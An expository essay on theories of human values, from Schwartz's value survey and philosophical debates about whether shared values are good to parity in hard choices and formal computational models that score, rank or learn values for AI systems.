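| Fitting an inner tendency to grow | Does its appeal lie in something other than reward or praise? | Some do, but power mostly does not |

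Respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey rate how important each value is as a guiding principle, but they don't say why. One man may rate wealth at 6 because he wants his children to be safe, and another may give it the same rating because he wants wealth for its own sake.

Schwartz's ten values cover both intrinsic and extrinsic goals, as Kasser and Ryan define them. The power items "wealth" and "social recognition" closely match two of the extrinsic goals, and the benevolence item "true friendship" resembles the intrinsic goal of affiliation. In a sample of adults, Kasser and Ryan found that people who placed relatively high importance on extrinsic goals had less vitality and more physical symptoms. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Goals*, Schmuck, Kasser and Ryan found that German students who focused on intrinsic goals had high well-being, as American students had in earlier work. In *A Meta-Analysis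 of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues combined the results of many studies. They concluded that focusing on money, beauty and influence at the expense of growth and caring is psychologically harmful, according to PsyPost's *New research sheds light on the psychological dark side*.

Hardship makes people value wealth and security more and could also make them unhappy, so it may partly explain the link between these values and unhappiness. Even if caring about others does make people happier, this shows only that benevolence is a good means to happiness, not that it is good in itself.

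### Terminal and instrumental values

Rokeach tried to build something like the distinction between ends and means into his questionnaire. His terminal values are end states, such as salvation and world peace, and his instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. He also thought that terminal values could be personal or social, while instrumental values concerned either morality or competence.

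Schwartz dropped the distinction between terminal values (phrased as nouns) and instrumental values (phrased as adjectives) because the two mixed freely on the maps of his data. Earlier maps had separated them, but he thinks this was probably because people used the rating scale differently for each list. His survey avoids this by having respondents rate their most and least important values first.

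His next reason is that any value can be either a means or an end, as Rokeach himself partly recognised. Someone may want world peace because it would make her family safer, while someone else may rate "helpful" highly because he values helpfulness for its own sake.

In Weishut's study, 166 Israeli teachers gave almost the same ratings to the noun and adjective forms of 16 values. The two forms also had almost the same correlations with the teachers' backgrounds and attitudes.

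These are good reasons not to have two lists, but they do not refute the distinction between wanting something as an end and wanting it as a means, because Rokeach's lists never measured that distinction properly. "Honest" describes a way of behaving, but a person can want to be honest for its own sake. Weishut's results show that changing "honest" to "honesty" makes little difference to how people rate it, as one would expect if people's reasons for valuing honesty do not depend on the word's grammatical form.

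More generally, a statistical method can fail to separate two different things. Suppose everyone in a sample wants money only for the freedom it buys, and therefore rates the two equally. Their ratings would correlate perfectly, and a map would put both items at the same point, even though money is only a means to freedom for them. If the state began to pay everyone a generous income for life, these people would stop caring about earning more, whereas the miser would still care. To find out which values people hold as ends, researchers would have to ask people what they would still want if it brought them nothing further, or watch what they do when the link between means and end breaks.

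### From "everyone values it" to "it is valuable"

Schwartz's evidence that people across the world share certain values can seem to show that these values are correct. For benevolence, the argument would go like this:

1. People in every society value benevolence.
2. To value something is to regard it as worth wanting.
3. If people in every society regard something as worth wanting, it is worth wanting.
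4. Therefore, benevolence is worth wanting.

The first premise is an empirical claim, and Schwartz's surveys support it for literate societies. The second follows if "desirable" means worth wanting in the view of the person concerned. Both premises are only about what people think is worth wanting, not about whether anything is.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. The argument makes this move in its third premise. Hume's point means that surveys cannot establish the premise, however many countries they cover, though the premise could still be true.

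One way to defend the third premise is to say that "valuable" means "valued by everyone". Moore's open question argument (1903) is an objection to definitions of this kind. Someone who knows that everyone values a thing can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor cannot sensibly ask whether he is unmarried. The two expressions therefore seem to have different meanings. Many philosophers think this proves less than Moore hoped, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Being valuable might likewise turn out to be the same as being valued in some way, even though the words differ in meaning. Anyone who claims this still has to give a reason, as chemists did for water.

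John Stuart Mill seems to have made the same move in 1861, when he defended the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that in the same way the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore objected that "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" means that they ought to desire it, and people can desire things they ought not to.

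Mill's defenders reply that he was offering evidence, not a definition. He said himself that nobody can prove claims about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense. On this reading, arguments about what is good can appeal only to what people desire after experience and reflection, and even that may mislead. This reading is fairer to Mill, but it weakens the third premise to the claim that agreement is a sign of value.

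How strongly agreement on a value suggests that the value is good depends on why people agree. If ten witnesses describe the same car, their agreement is good evidence if each of them saw it, but not if they all read the description in a newspaper. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that makes them unreliable. Groups whose members cared for each other may have survived better, and their descendants would then value benevolence whether or not it is good. Schwartz's explanation of the ten values raises the same difficulty, because he derives them from what individuals and groups need in order to survive and cooperate. If his explanation is right, people would agree on these values whether or not they were good, so their agreement is weak evidence of what is worth wanting. Benevolence may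 still be worthwhile, but its defenders need some other argument.

### What people would value under ideal conditions

The best reply to these objections gives up the claim that whatever people value now is valuable. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), the philosopher David Lewis says that something is a value exactly when it is of the right category and we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He called this a dispositional theory because it concerns how people are disposed to respond, not how they happen to be responding.

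Several terms in the definition need explaining. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who despises his craving, for example, does not want to have it, so he does not value smoking. Only things people can desire therefore belong to the right category. Conditions are ideal when a person has thoroughly imagined what the thing would be like. "We" may include everyone, if everyone would respond the same way, but in the extreme case a person who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself.

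This theory is attractive because it needs no mysterious facts beyond human psychology. It also explains why people who judge something good usually have some motivation to pursue it, and it allows that they could be wrong, because they may not have imagined the thing well enough.

It also makes Schwartz's surveys modestly relevant. If people across the world value benevolence, this is some evidence that "we" can include most of humanity. But a respondent who rates "correcting injustice, care for the weak" has hardly imagined a just society in depth. Maio and Olson found that people often changed their ratings after analysing their reasons, which suggests that ordinary ratings may differ from those people would give after more thought.

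Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, proposed different ideal conditions, under which an action is right if a person would desire to do it after reasoning according to valid principles. One possible principle is that if a person can relieve someone's pain by acting in a certain way, acting in that way is desirable, other things being equal. If this principle is valid, someone who accepted the facts but not the conclusion would be making a mistake in reasoning, like a person who wants an end, knows the only means to it and sees nothing desirable in taking the means. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, all judgments that an action is right would strictly be false, unless people revised their idea of rightness, perhaps by making it relative to the person judging.

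Sigrún Svavarsdóttir has two main objections to dispositional theories. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020), she describes someone who is concerned to keep her surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this has great value. Lewis could reply that this person merely desires neatness and does not want to have that desire. But she might be content to be tidy and still have the same doubt. Lewis thought that anyone who claimed a thing could be valuable without our being disposed to value it, or the reverse, owed him a detailed story of how this could happen. Svavarsdóttir thinks there are such stories, including a theological one.

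Her other objection is that the theory doesn't explain why a person should care about the answer. Suppose an infallible oracle tells a man that he would value solitude if he imagined it fully. He may fairly ask, "So what?" Svavarsdóttir suggests that Lewis's defenders should reply that the point of asking what is valuable is to do the imagining and feeling oneself. An oracle's answer would then spoil the exercise, as naming the murderer on the first page spoils a thriller. This explains well why people reflect on their lives, but it fits less well when the question is whether to harm somebody else, because getting the right answer then matters more than the exercise. She concludes that the theory works better as a proposal to change the concept of value than as an analysis of the existing one.

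### Power as a test case

Power, which includes dominance over other people, is a hard case for anyone who thinks that shared values must be good ones.

A defender of the argument from agreement could point out that people everywhere recognise power but do not all value it, so the first premise fails and the argument does not show that power is good. This answer is right, but the reason is wrong, because the same argument would imply that dominance is good if a survey found that everyone admired it.

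Wanting power is easy to defend when it serves a good purpose. Almost nobody thinks it wrong for a mayor to want the authority she needs to close a dangerous bridge. People are suspicious of wanting dominance for its own sake, but the survey does not separate the two motives.

Lewis's theory can rule out some of these desires. A politician may love giving orders but wish he didn't, and so not value dominance. Others might want dominance less once they had vividly imagined what it does to the people under them. But a confident tyrant could imagine this and still be glad that he enjoys ruling. Dominance is a value for people like him if the "we" in Lewis's theory refers only to them, but if it refers to everyone, and people would never agree about dominance, then it may not be a value. The same would apply to anything else they would disagree about.

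Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been disposed differently. The worry is that most people think cruelty would still be bad even if everyone, after careful thought, approved of it. Smith's theory supports a firmer verdict on the tyrant if the principle about relieving pain is valid, because the tyrant's reasoning would then be faulty, but a tyrant would dispute that the principle is valid.

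Valuing could also create value in a more limited way. As Korsgaard presents the dispute, Moore and Kant disagreed about whether some things are good as ends because people take an interest in them. A plausible example is stamp collecting. A complete set would be worth nothing if nobody had ever cared about stamps, but a collector's interest seems to make completing it worthwhile. Dominance is different because it requires someone to submit, and that person usually has an interest in not submitting. If one person's interest can make something good, another's should be able to count against it. So even people who think valuing can create value have a reason to doubt that it makes dominance valuable.

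### Can one scale measure all values?

The SVS uses the same numbers, from −1 to 7, for every value. Yet Schwartz uses ratings partly because people may experience some values, such as health (a personal goal) and social order (a social one), as incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them both. Respondents can rate each value without comparing the two directly, but researchers who calculate centred scores then subtract one rating from another as if the numbers were on the same scale.

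Schwartz could defend this by distinguishing how strongly people care from how much things are worth. Strength of concern may be a single psychological quantity, even if the things people care about share no common measure. This defence is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to predict behaviour, but it does not justify concluding that a value rated 6 is worth twice as much as a value rated 3, or that a person would accept two units of the lower-rated value in exchange for one unit of the higher-rated value.

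Some people would refuse any such exchange. *The heterogeneity of human value types*, a forum post about AI alignment, observes that people tend to reject trade-offs over religious commandments and wedding vows, but not over their choice of film or hotel. A devout man and a keen traveller could both rate their favourite value 7, but only the traveller would give up some of it for a better salary.

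Nolan notes that a person with several values can still give every outcome a total score by adding up the goods, if those goods are fully commensurable. Lewis thought that real values are not fully commensurable, and that they conflict so deeply that even God could not pursue some without betraying others.

Economists often model a person's choices as attempts to maximise a single quantity called utility. Nolan points out that a vast range of behaviour fits such a model, including behaviour with a different explanation. His example is a soldier who plants a flag on a hill because his captain ordered it. A model can assign the planted flag a high utility even though the soldier never cared about flags on hills. So being able to model all of someone's choices on one scale does not show that the person, or the things chosen, had a common measure.

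### Better, worse, equal or on a par

Two options can be compared even if they lack a common unit. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, writing in the New Statesman (2021), credits Aristotle with noticing that no single scale measures the true value of both beds and shoes. A person can still judge that a superb bed is better than a worthless pair of shoes. The comparison becomes difficult when neither option is clearly better.

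Suppose a student is choosing between careers in law and graphic design, and after long thought judges neither to be better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement would break the tie, so an extra £1,000 a year in law would make it the better choice. Most people in her position would still find the choice hard, so the careers are not equal, even though neither is better.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls this relation being "on a par". When two options are on a par, each is better in some respects and their overall value is roughly similar, but neither is at least as good as the other. The options facing the woman with the job offer may be on a par, since the promotion and staying near her father are good in very different ways.

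Parity also differs from equality in being non-transitive. If *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*. But law with the extra £1,000 is on a par with design, and design is on a par with law at the original salary, even though law with the extra money is better than law without it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this makes parity especially difficult for robots. A program that sorts options into a single order, with ties, cannot represent parity.

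Many philosophers would explain hard choices without a fourth relation. The student may not know which career is better, or "better career" may be too vague to settle the question. Chang replies that nothing about the options forbids flipping a coin in cases of uncertainty, vagueness or complete incomparability, whereas in a hard choice, how the options compare never makes it permissible. Her contrast captures why flipping a coin over whether to have children seems wrong. But it is less convincing for uncertainty, since someone who does not know which of two surgeons is safer has good reason to find out before flipping a coin.

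Chang thinks that people can resolve hard choices by committing themselves. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, uses the example of choosing a partner. Before the choice, Harry is on a par with Tom and Dick. By committing to Harry, a person makes him the best one to spend a life with. If the person drifts into a relationship with Harry without committing, he remains on a par with the others. This is another limited version of the claim that valuing makes things valuable. Commitment adds value only when the options are already on a par, so a tyrant could not make dominance good by committing to it if it was already worse than the alternatives.

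### Parity in the design of AI

Chang believes that designers of AI systems make two mistakes about values. Cheng reports that the first is to replace a value with something measurable that is not itself a value. For example, a hiring program meant to find the best candidate may match applicants' CVs to those of current staff, and so reject good people just because they are different. The second is to assume that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang says in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), that ethics, law and economics rest on the same assumption.

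She also insists that preferences are not values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found a similar confusion. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. A system that learns what people prefer may miss both what they value on reflection and what is worth valuing.

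Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and refer them to people. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which she and her colleagues are developing such a system, using simplified "toy" models. If two job candidates were on a par, the program would alert the hiring committee, whose members would decide which qualities mattered most to them. Their decision would shape how the program treated later cases.

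A simpler program that gave every candidate a total score and alerted the committee whenever two scores were close would not capture parity. It would treat a job with an extra £1,000 as on a par with the same job without it, although the first is clearly better. It would also need the common scale that Chang says does not exist.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) agrees that current designs have a problem, but uses "hard choices" for all cases in which several objectives make options incommensurable. Wang argues that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot identify such cases, and that asking a human is not enough in many settings. For example, a system that must act within a second has no time to ask.

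It is also unclear whether a machine could ever resolve a hard choice alone. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves, and Chang agrees that machines can never do this. She allows that a machine might predict what a person would commit to, but holds that the prediction cannot replace the commitment, because the option becomes better only when the person commits. Someone who thinks hard choices are merely uncertain would disagree, because on that view one of the student's possible careers was better all along, and a machine that predicted well enough could identify it.

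## Formal models of values built on social psychology

A program that assigns tasks to volunteers or plans a driver's route can take people's values into account only if those values are in a form it can calculate with. Questionnaire scores are numbers, but a route planner cannot choose a road from a driver's universalism score of 5.2 alone. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to relate values to such choices, and many of them start from Schwartz's theory.

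### What a formal model has to represent

Each feature in the psychological definition of a value suggests something a formal model should be able to represent. The claim that values conflict, which comes from the value circle rather than the definition, suggests another.

| Claim in the psychology | What a formal model needs | What the theory leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Values are desirable goals | A way to compare states of the world by how well they serve each value | Which observable facts count as serving it |
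| Values apply across situations | A way to evaluate the same value in many contexts | How the context changes what the value requires |
| Values are standards for judging | A rule that takes an action or outcome and gives a verdict | The threshold between acceptable and unacceptable |
| Values differ in importance | An order of the values, or a weight for each | How much of one value makes up for a loss of another |
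| Values can conflict or agree | A relation between values | Which actions bring them into conflict, and how badly |
| Values are tied to emotion | A link between values and feelings | How feelings affect the choice |

Schwartz's theory describes how people order values by importance, but that order leaves many choices unsettled. Suppose a town council ranks safety above nature and has to decide whether to fell an avenue of old trees that drivers occasionally hit. If safety has strict priority, the council should fell every tree near a road, however small the risk. Few people who rank safety first would accept that. Most would ask how many accidents the felling would prevent, and would keep the trees if the number were small enough. A model of their values therefore needs to specify how much loss of nature a given gain in safety justifies, which questionnaire ratings do not supply.

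The council would also need a threshold, such as the number of accidents a year that makes a road unsafe. It would need a condition that a computer can check, such as an accident count, because a computer cannot observe safety. A psychological theory can leave all this open because people work it out as they go, but a programmer has to specify it in advance or write a program that learns it.

### From fairness to a checkable property

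Osman and d'Inverno (2024) focus on how to turn an abstract value into a condition that can be checked. They presented their model in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* and explained it more fully in a longer 2024 paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. Like Schwartz, they treat values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, but they do not adopt his list. They want a system's values to come from the people it affects.

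Their main example is uHelp, an app for finding help among acquaintances, such as someone to lend chairs for a party. In design meetings, future users said that fairness mattered to them. For a group of single parents in Barcelona, this meant that nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. In another community, volunteers support older people who are not expected to volunteer themselves, so fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers instead.

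Osman and d'Inverno represent both meanings in one taxonomy, which runs from the abstract idea of fairness down to properties that a program can check:

| Kind of fairness | More specific idea | Checkable property |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | *p*₁: requests are in proportion to offers of help |
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | *p*₂: requests are in proportion to the times a person was chosen to help |
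| Fair treatment | Balanced division of labour | *p*₃: tasks are spread evenly among volunteers |
| Fair treatment | Fair reward | None yet |

The two properties for give and take differ because not everyone who offers help is chosen. Osman and d'Inverno imagine an app that starts with *p*₂. Some members keep offering help but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help themselves. The developers then add *p*₁, which gives people credit for offering.

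Formally, a taxonomy consists of nodes, arrows and an importance function. The nodes are either labels, such as "reciprocity", or checkable properties. Each arrow runs from a more general node to a more specific one. Properties appear only at the bottom, because a concrete test cannot be more general than an abstract idea. A node can have several parents. "Equal treatment", for example, can come under both "equality" and "social justice", two of Schwartz's items for universalism.

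The importance function assigns a number to a node or leaves its importance undefined. In the uHelp example, the numbers run from −1 (opposed) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (of the utmost importance). This scale allows for degrees of opposition, whereas the Schwartz Value Survey has only one rating for it.

The numbers must also be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance must combine the importance of its children. Osman and d'Inverno place three conditions on the rule for combining them. The order of the children must not matter, the parent of equally important children must have the same importance as they do, and raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's. These conditions keep the parent's importance between that of its least and most important children. Osman and d'Inverno use the simple average.

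People therefore do not need to rate every node. If a parent has an importance of 0.5 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. But some ratings cannot be made coherent. If the parent has 0.9 and one child has 0.2, the other would need 1.6, which is outside the scale.

### Importance in context

Each community can give its own importance to the properties in the shared taxonomy. In the example, the community for older people gives *p*₁ and *p*₂ an importance of 0 and *p*₃ an importance of 0.9. The single parents later see the new branch and like it, so they give *p*₁ an importance of 0.8 and *p*₃ an importance of 0.7. A taxonomy can belong to one person or to a group, and a separate taxonomy can record what one person believes about another's values.

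Here the model departs from Schwartz, as Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge. In Schwartz's theory, values have lasting importance to a person but affect a choice only when the situation makes them relevant. Osman and d'Inverno use importance to represent relevance as well, so a value that has no bearing on a situation gets a 0, just like a value the person does not care about. The woman with the job offer may care deeply about nature even though neither job affects it. A program that records her concern for nature as 0 loses information that will be relevant when she buys a car.

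The model could avoid this by storing a lasting importance for each value and multiplying it by a relevance that depends on the situation. Only the relevance would then fall to 0 when nature was not at stake.

### Scoring a community for fairness

Once a taxonomy has properties and importances, a program can calculate how well someone's behaviour fits it. Osman and d'Inverno call this alignment and propose the formula

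alignment = sum of (importance × degree of satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

The degree of satisfaction measures how fully the behaviour meets a property. In words, *p*₁ is the rule that people should not ask for more help than they volunteer. But both papers print the condition backwards, requiring requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, so a member who only requested help would score best. The calculation here uses offers divided by requests and otherwise follows their method.

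Suppose the members of a community offered help 120 times and asked for it 40 times, so the ratio of offers to requests is 3. The designers have to choose a maximum ratio, say 5. For ratios above 1, the degree of satisfaction is (ratio − 1) ÷ (maximum − 1), or (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5 in this case. For ratios of 1 or less, it is the ratio minus 1. With 40 offers and 120 requests, it would be 1/3 − 1, or about −0.67.

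For *p*₃, the program measures how far the division of tasks is from perfectly even. If the difference is below a chosen threshold, the degree of satisfaction is 1 − difference ÷ threshold. For example, a difference of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.2 give a degree of satisfaction of 0.9.

Osman and d'Inverno's example uses these same two results, 0.5 and 0.9, with an importance of 1 for *p*₁ and 0.5 for *p*₃:

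| Property | Importance | Satisfaction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁: requests in proportion to offers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| *p*₃: tasks spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The products add up to 0.95, and dividing by two properties gives an alignment of 0.475.

This score mixes how fairly people behave with how much they care about fairness, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. If its members came to care half as much about each property but behaved as before, their score would halve.

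The alignment also depends on which properties the program counts. The single parents' taxonomy still contains *p*₂, with an importance of 0. Osman and d'Inverno describe hiding such branches as an optional step that makes the taxonomy easier to read. But if *p*₂ stays in the calculation, the program divides by three and the alignment falls to about 0.32.

The property also no longer matches the original idea. Members who ask for exactly as much help as they offer score 0, although their give and take is perfectly balanced, while those who offer five times as much as they ask for score 1. And a total for the whole community can hide one person who asks every week and never helps. An engineer could fix each of these problems, for example by checking members one at a time, but every fix requires a decision about what fairness means, and the psychology of values doesn't determine which decision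 is right.

### Values that always conflict

The arrows in a taxonomy run only from general ideas to specific ones, so they cannot represent a conflict between two values. A conflict appears only in the results, when an action satisfies a property of one value and violates a property of another. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) formally models conflict between values. It starts from Schwartz's claim that pursuing any value has consequences that conflict with some values and agree with others.

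In their model, each value has a level that an action can raise, lower or leave unchanged, depending on the situation. For a given action and situation, two values conflict if the action raises one and lowers the other, and conform if it raises both or lowers both. Suppose a shopper who values both frugality and quality buys a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200. Her purchase serves frugality and goes against quality, so the two values conflict. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it serves both values, so they conform.

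Chhogyal and colleagues call two values inherently conflicting if every action that affects either of them, in any situation, raises one and lowers the other. One of their examples is a free market economy and a regulated economy, because they say any action that promotes one goes against the other. They define the relation, give examples and prove what follows from it, but they do not prove that inherently conflicting values exist.

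Chhogyal and colleagues' main result is that two values that both inherently conflict with a third must rise and fall together. Let e(*v*) be the effect of an action on a value *v*: +1 if the action raises it, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it does neither. If *u* inherently conflicts with *v*, then e(*u*) = −e(*v*) for every action in every situation. If *w* also inherently conflicts with *v*, then e(*w*) = −e(*v*), so e(*u*) = e(*w*). They suggest treating such a pair as a single value, which means that no value can have more than one inherent opposite.

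Opposite values on Schwartz's circle cannot be inherently conflicting in this sense. Universalism and benevolence both lie opposite self-enhancement, which includes power. If each of them always conflicted with power, they would have to be the same value, but they can lead to different choices, as in the example of the hiring panel. Schwartz claims only that opposite values tend to conflict. A mayor who seeks authority to close a dangerous bridge, for example, gains power and protects strangers at the same time.

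The difference matters when a program has to decide whether someone's values are consistent. Chhogyal and colleagues call a set of values inconsistent if it contains an inherently conflicting pair. If a programmer treated Schwartz's opposing values as such pairs, almost everyone would count as inconsistent, because most people give some importance to values on both sides of the circle. A more faithful version of Schwartz's claim would be statistical, namely that among the actions people usually choose between, those that promote power hinder universalism more often than not, although nobody has the data to say how often.

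Some narrower commitments are better described as inherently in conflict. Chhogyal and colleagues also give the example of pro-choice and pro-life values, which are closer to attitudes than to values in Schwartz's sense. A ban on abortion clearly promotes one and goes against the other. But even these values may not conflict over every policy. Free childcare might lead to fewer abortions while giving pregnant women more choice, so people on both sides could welcome it.

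### Arguments that appeal to values

A model can also use values to settle arguments without measuring how well each option serves those values. The computer scientists Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson work on value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. According to Osman and d'Inverno, its central idea is that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the social values it advances.

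The rule is that an argument defeats another argument it attacks, unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. For the woman with the job offer, one argument is that she should accept because she has worked towards this promotion for years (achievement). Another is that she should stay because her father depends on her (benevolence). Each attacks the other. If she ranks benevolence higher, the argument for staying defeats the argument for accepting, but not the reverse, so she should stay. If her employer ranks achievement higher, he should conclude by the same rule that she should accept. They can reach different conclusions even if they agree on all the facts and arguments.

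This approach needs only a ranking of values, which Schwartz's questionnaires can provide. People can also follow its explanations, because a program can show which argument won and the value behind it. However, the approach ignores how much is at stake for each value. If benevolence ranks higher, the argument for staying wins whether her father needs help every day or would just like to see her more often. Someone could add a new argument for each case, but they would then be doing the weighing that the model leaves out.

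### Learning values from behaviour

Weights can represent how much each value matters to a person, but people rarely know their own weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a method for inferring them from what people do. They illustrate their model with a driver choosing between two routes. The table scores each route on travel time (efficiency) and fuel use (sustainability). Scores closer to zero are better because they mean less time or fuel.

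| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total when efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, but he should still take the slower highway because it saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. The highway scores 0.3 lower than the city route on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so he would prefer the city route only if efficiency had more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. A program that put the more important value first would send him through the city.

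The meaning of the weights depends on the units. If the program measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 and −0.6, and the totals would be −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway. The city route would now have the higher total, although the driver's weights were the same as before. "Efficiency is twice as important to him" therefore gives an exchange rate between time and fuel only if we also know how much of each counts as one unit.

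The method has two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and rate how much better one route serves that value, using a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the routes are equally good. For efficiency, the city route in the table would get 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.57, against the highway. A neural network then learns a scoring rule that reproduces these ratings. Experts have to rate how much better a route is because the weights depend on the size of the difference, which can't be determined from knowing only which route is better.

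The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The program guesses the person's weights, predicts how someone with those weights would act, and adjusts the weights until the predictions match what the person does.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen. In a firefighting simulation, agents weighed professionalism, which includes avoiding reckless risks, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

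The second simulation used a road network of 714 segments based on part of Shanghai. The program learned to choose the same routes as the agents it had observed, but sometimes got their values wrong. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. In this network, cars use less fuel on faster roads, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who cares about the environment often take the same route, and watching them for longer would not help the program tell them apart. In a city where the fast roads used more fuel, however, the program might choose a fuel-saving detour that the original agent would never have taken.

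These tests show that the method can recover a weighted sum when agents maximise one, but people may not do so. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone in a domain understands each value in much the same way, although this understanding can vary between countries, as it does for protecting the environment in Brazil and Britain. And they assume that nobody opposes any of the values.

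### Values as conclusions from evidence

The models described so far take a person's values as given or infer them as an outside observer would. The psychologist Francesco Rigoli asks how people arrive at their ultimate values, the ones they do not hold for the sake of anything else. He treats this as Bayesian inference, in which people start with some degree of belief and revise it as they get new evidence.

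Bayes' rule says how large the revision should be:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a novice monk gives odds of 1 to 1 that solitude is valuable in itself. After some months alone, he feels deeply content. If he considers this contentment three times as likely when solitude is valuable in itself as when it is not, his new odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

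This kind of model can explain why two people draw different values from the same experience. If another novice thinks that contentment has nothing to do with ultimate value, his ratio is 1, and the same months alone leave his belief unchanged. But the monk needs a view about which experiences are evidence of value before he can apply Bayes' rule, and the rule does not establish whether that view is correct. His probability also differs from a weight, because he could be 75% sure that solitude is valuable and still think it a minor good compared with friendship.

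### Is a utility function the wrong kind of model?

A model that scores each option by adding up weighted values is a utility function. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, argued in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) that the usual notion of preference behind such functions does not adequately define human values. People's choices depend on how the options are described, which a consistent utility function does not allow. A record of preferences also shows little about where they came from, so it is a poor guide to new situations. For example, someone who has only ever chosen between letters and telephone calls has no stored preference about whether an employer should read staff emails.

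Sotala wants a model of values to be psychologically realistic and testable, and to explain what values do in the mind. The model should allow values to conflict within a person and to change, and it should extend to situations nobody has met before. He proposes that values are mental representations whose emotional colouring depends on context, and that the brain uses them to track how rewarding things are likely to be. Emotion is central to this proposal. Schwartz also includes emotion in his definition, but Osman and d'Inverno leave it to future work.

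One reply is that a model need not copy the way people think. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people may judge by quick intuition without adding anything up. They suggest that a weighted sum could still represent the results of people's deliberation accurately enough for a program to use, though they have yet to test this in real situations. The reply is reasonable for a route planner, where the same few considerations apply every day. It is weaker for a general assistant, which has to handle unfamiliar situations, where a summary of past choices is least reliable.

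These models also keep more information than a single total does. A program that scores efficiency and sustainability separately can show the driver that the highway is better for one and worse for the other before it resolves the conflict. If his priorities change, the program can adjust the weights without relearning what each value means.

Values that a person refuses to trade off against others are harder to model. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a property can concern an action itself and not only its results, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. But their alignment formula takes an average, so a program could choose a lie over an honest option if the lie scored well enough on other properties. To make the rule absolute, a designer would have to exclude every option that breaks it before adding up the scores. That is easy to program, but ratings of importance do not show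 which values a person treats as absolute.

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, add that people often compromise their values for a while and return to them later. They describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager tells her to. A model that judged each action separately might underestimate how much she values honesty. They argue that AI systems should reason about values over long periods. Scoring a whole sequence of actions, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, partly achieves this. However, if the scores are simply summed, one serious lapse can get the same total as a steady habit of small lies.

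### Are Schwartz's values too abstract?

Tzeng and Dignum think Schwartz's theory is a good starting point for building values into AI systems, because it describes how values support and oppose each other and has evidence from many countries. But they consider his values too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but also brings jobs and prosperity. Two people who both care about the good of the community can disagree about the factory, one defending it because of the jobs and the other opposing it because of the pollution. A program therefore can't predict which side either person will take just from their high rating of self-transcendence.

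Schwartz could reply that this abstraction is deliberate and that he never claimed a value alone determines an action, since people also have to see the action as an instance of the value. The finer list of nineteen values helps a little because it separates concern for nature from concern for people, but concern for people can still count both for and against a factory that employs people and makes them ill.

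Osman and d'Inverno respond by adding the missing levels. Under "the good of the community", a taxonomy could have one property for the number of jobs and another for the amount of pollution in the river. A program could then check both, and the two sides could see exactly where they disagree. This helps, but somebody still has to decide how many jobs make up for how much pollution, which is now a trade-off within a single value. Schwartz's theory provides even less guidance on that than on the balance between basic values.

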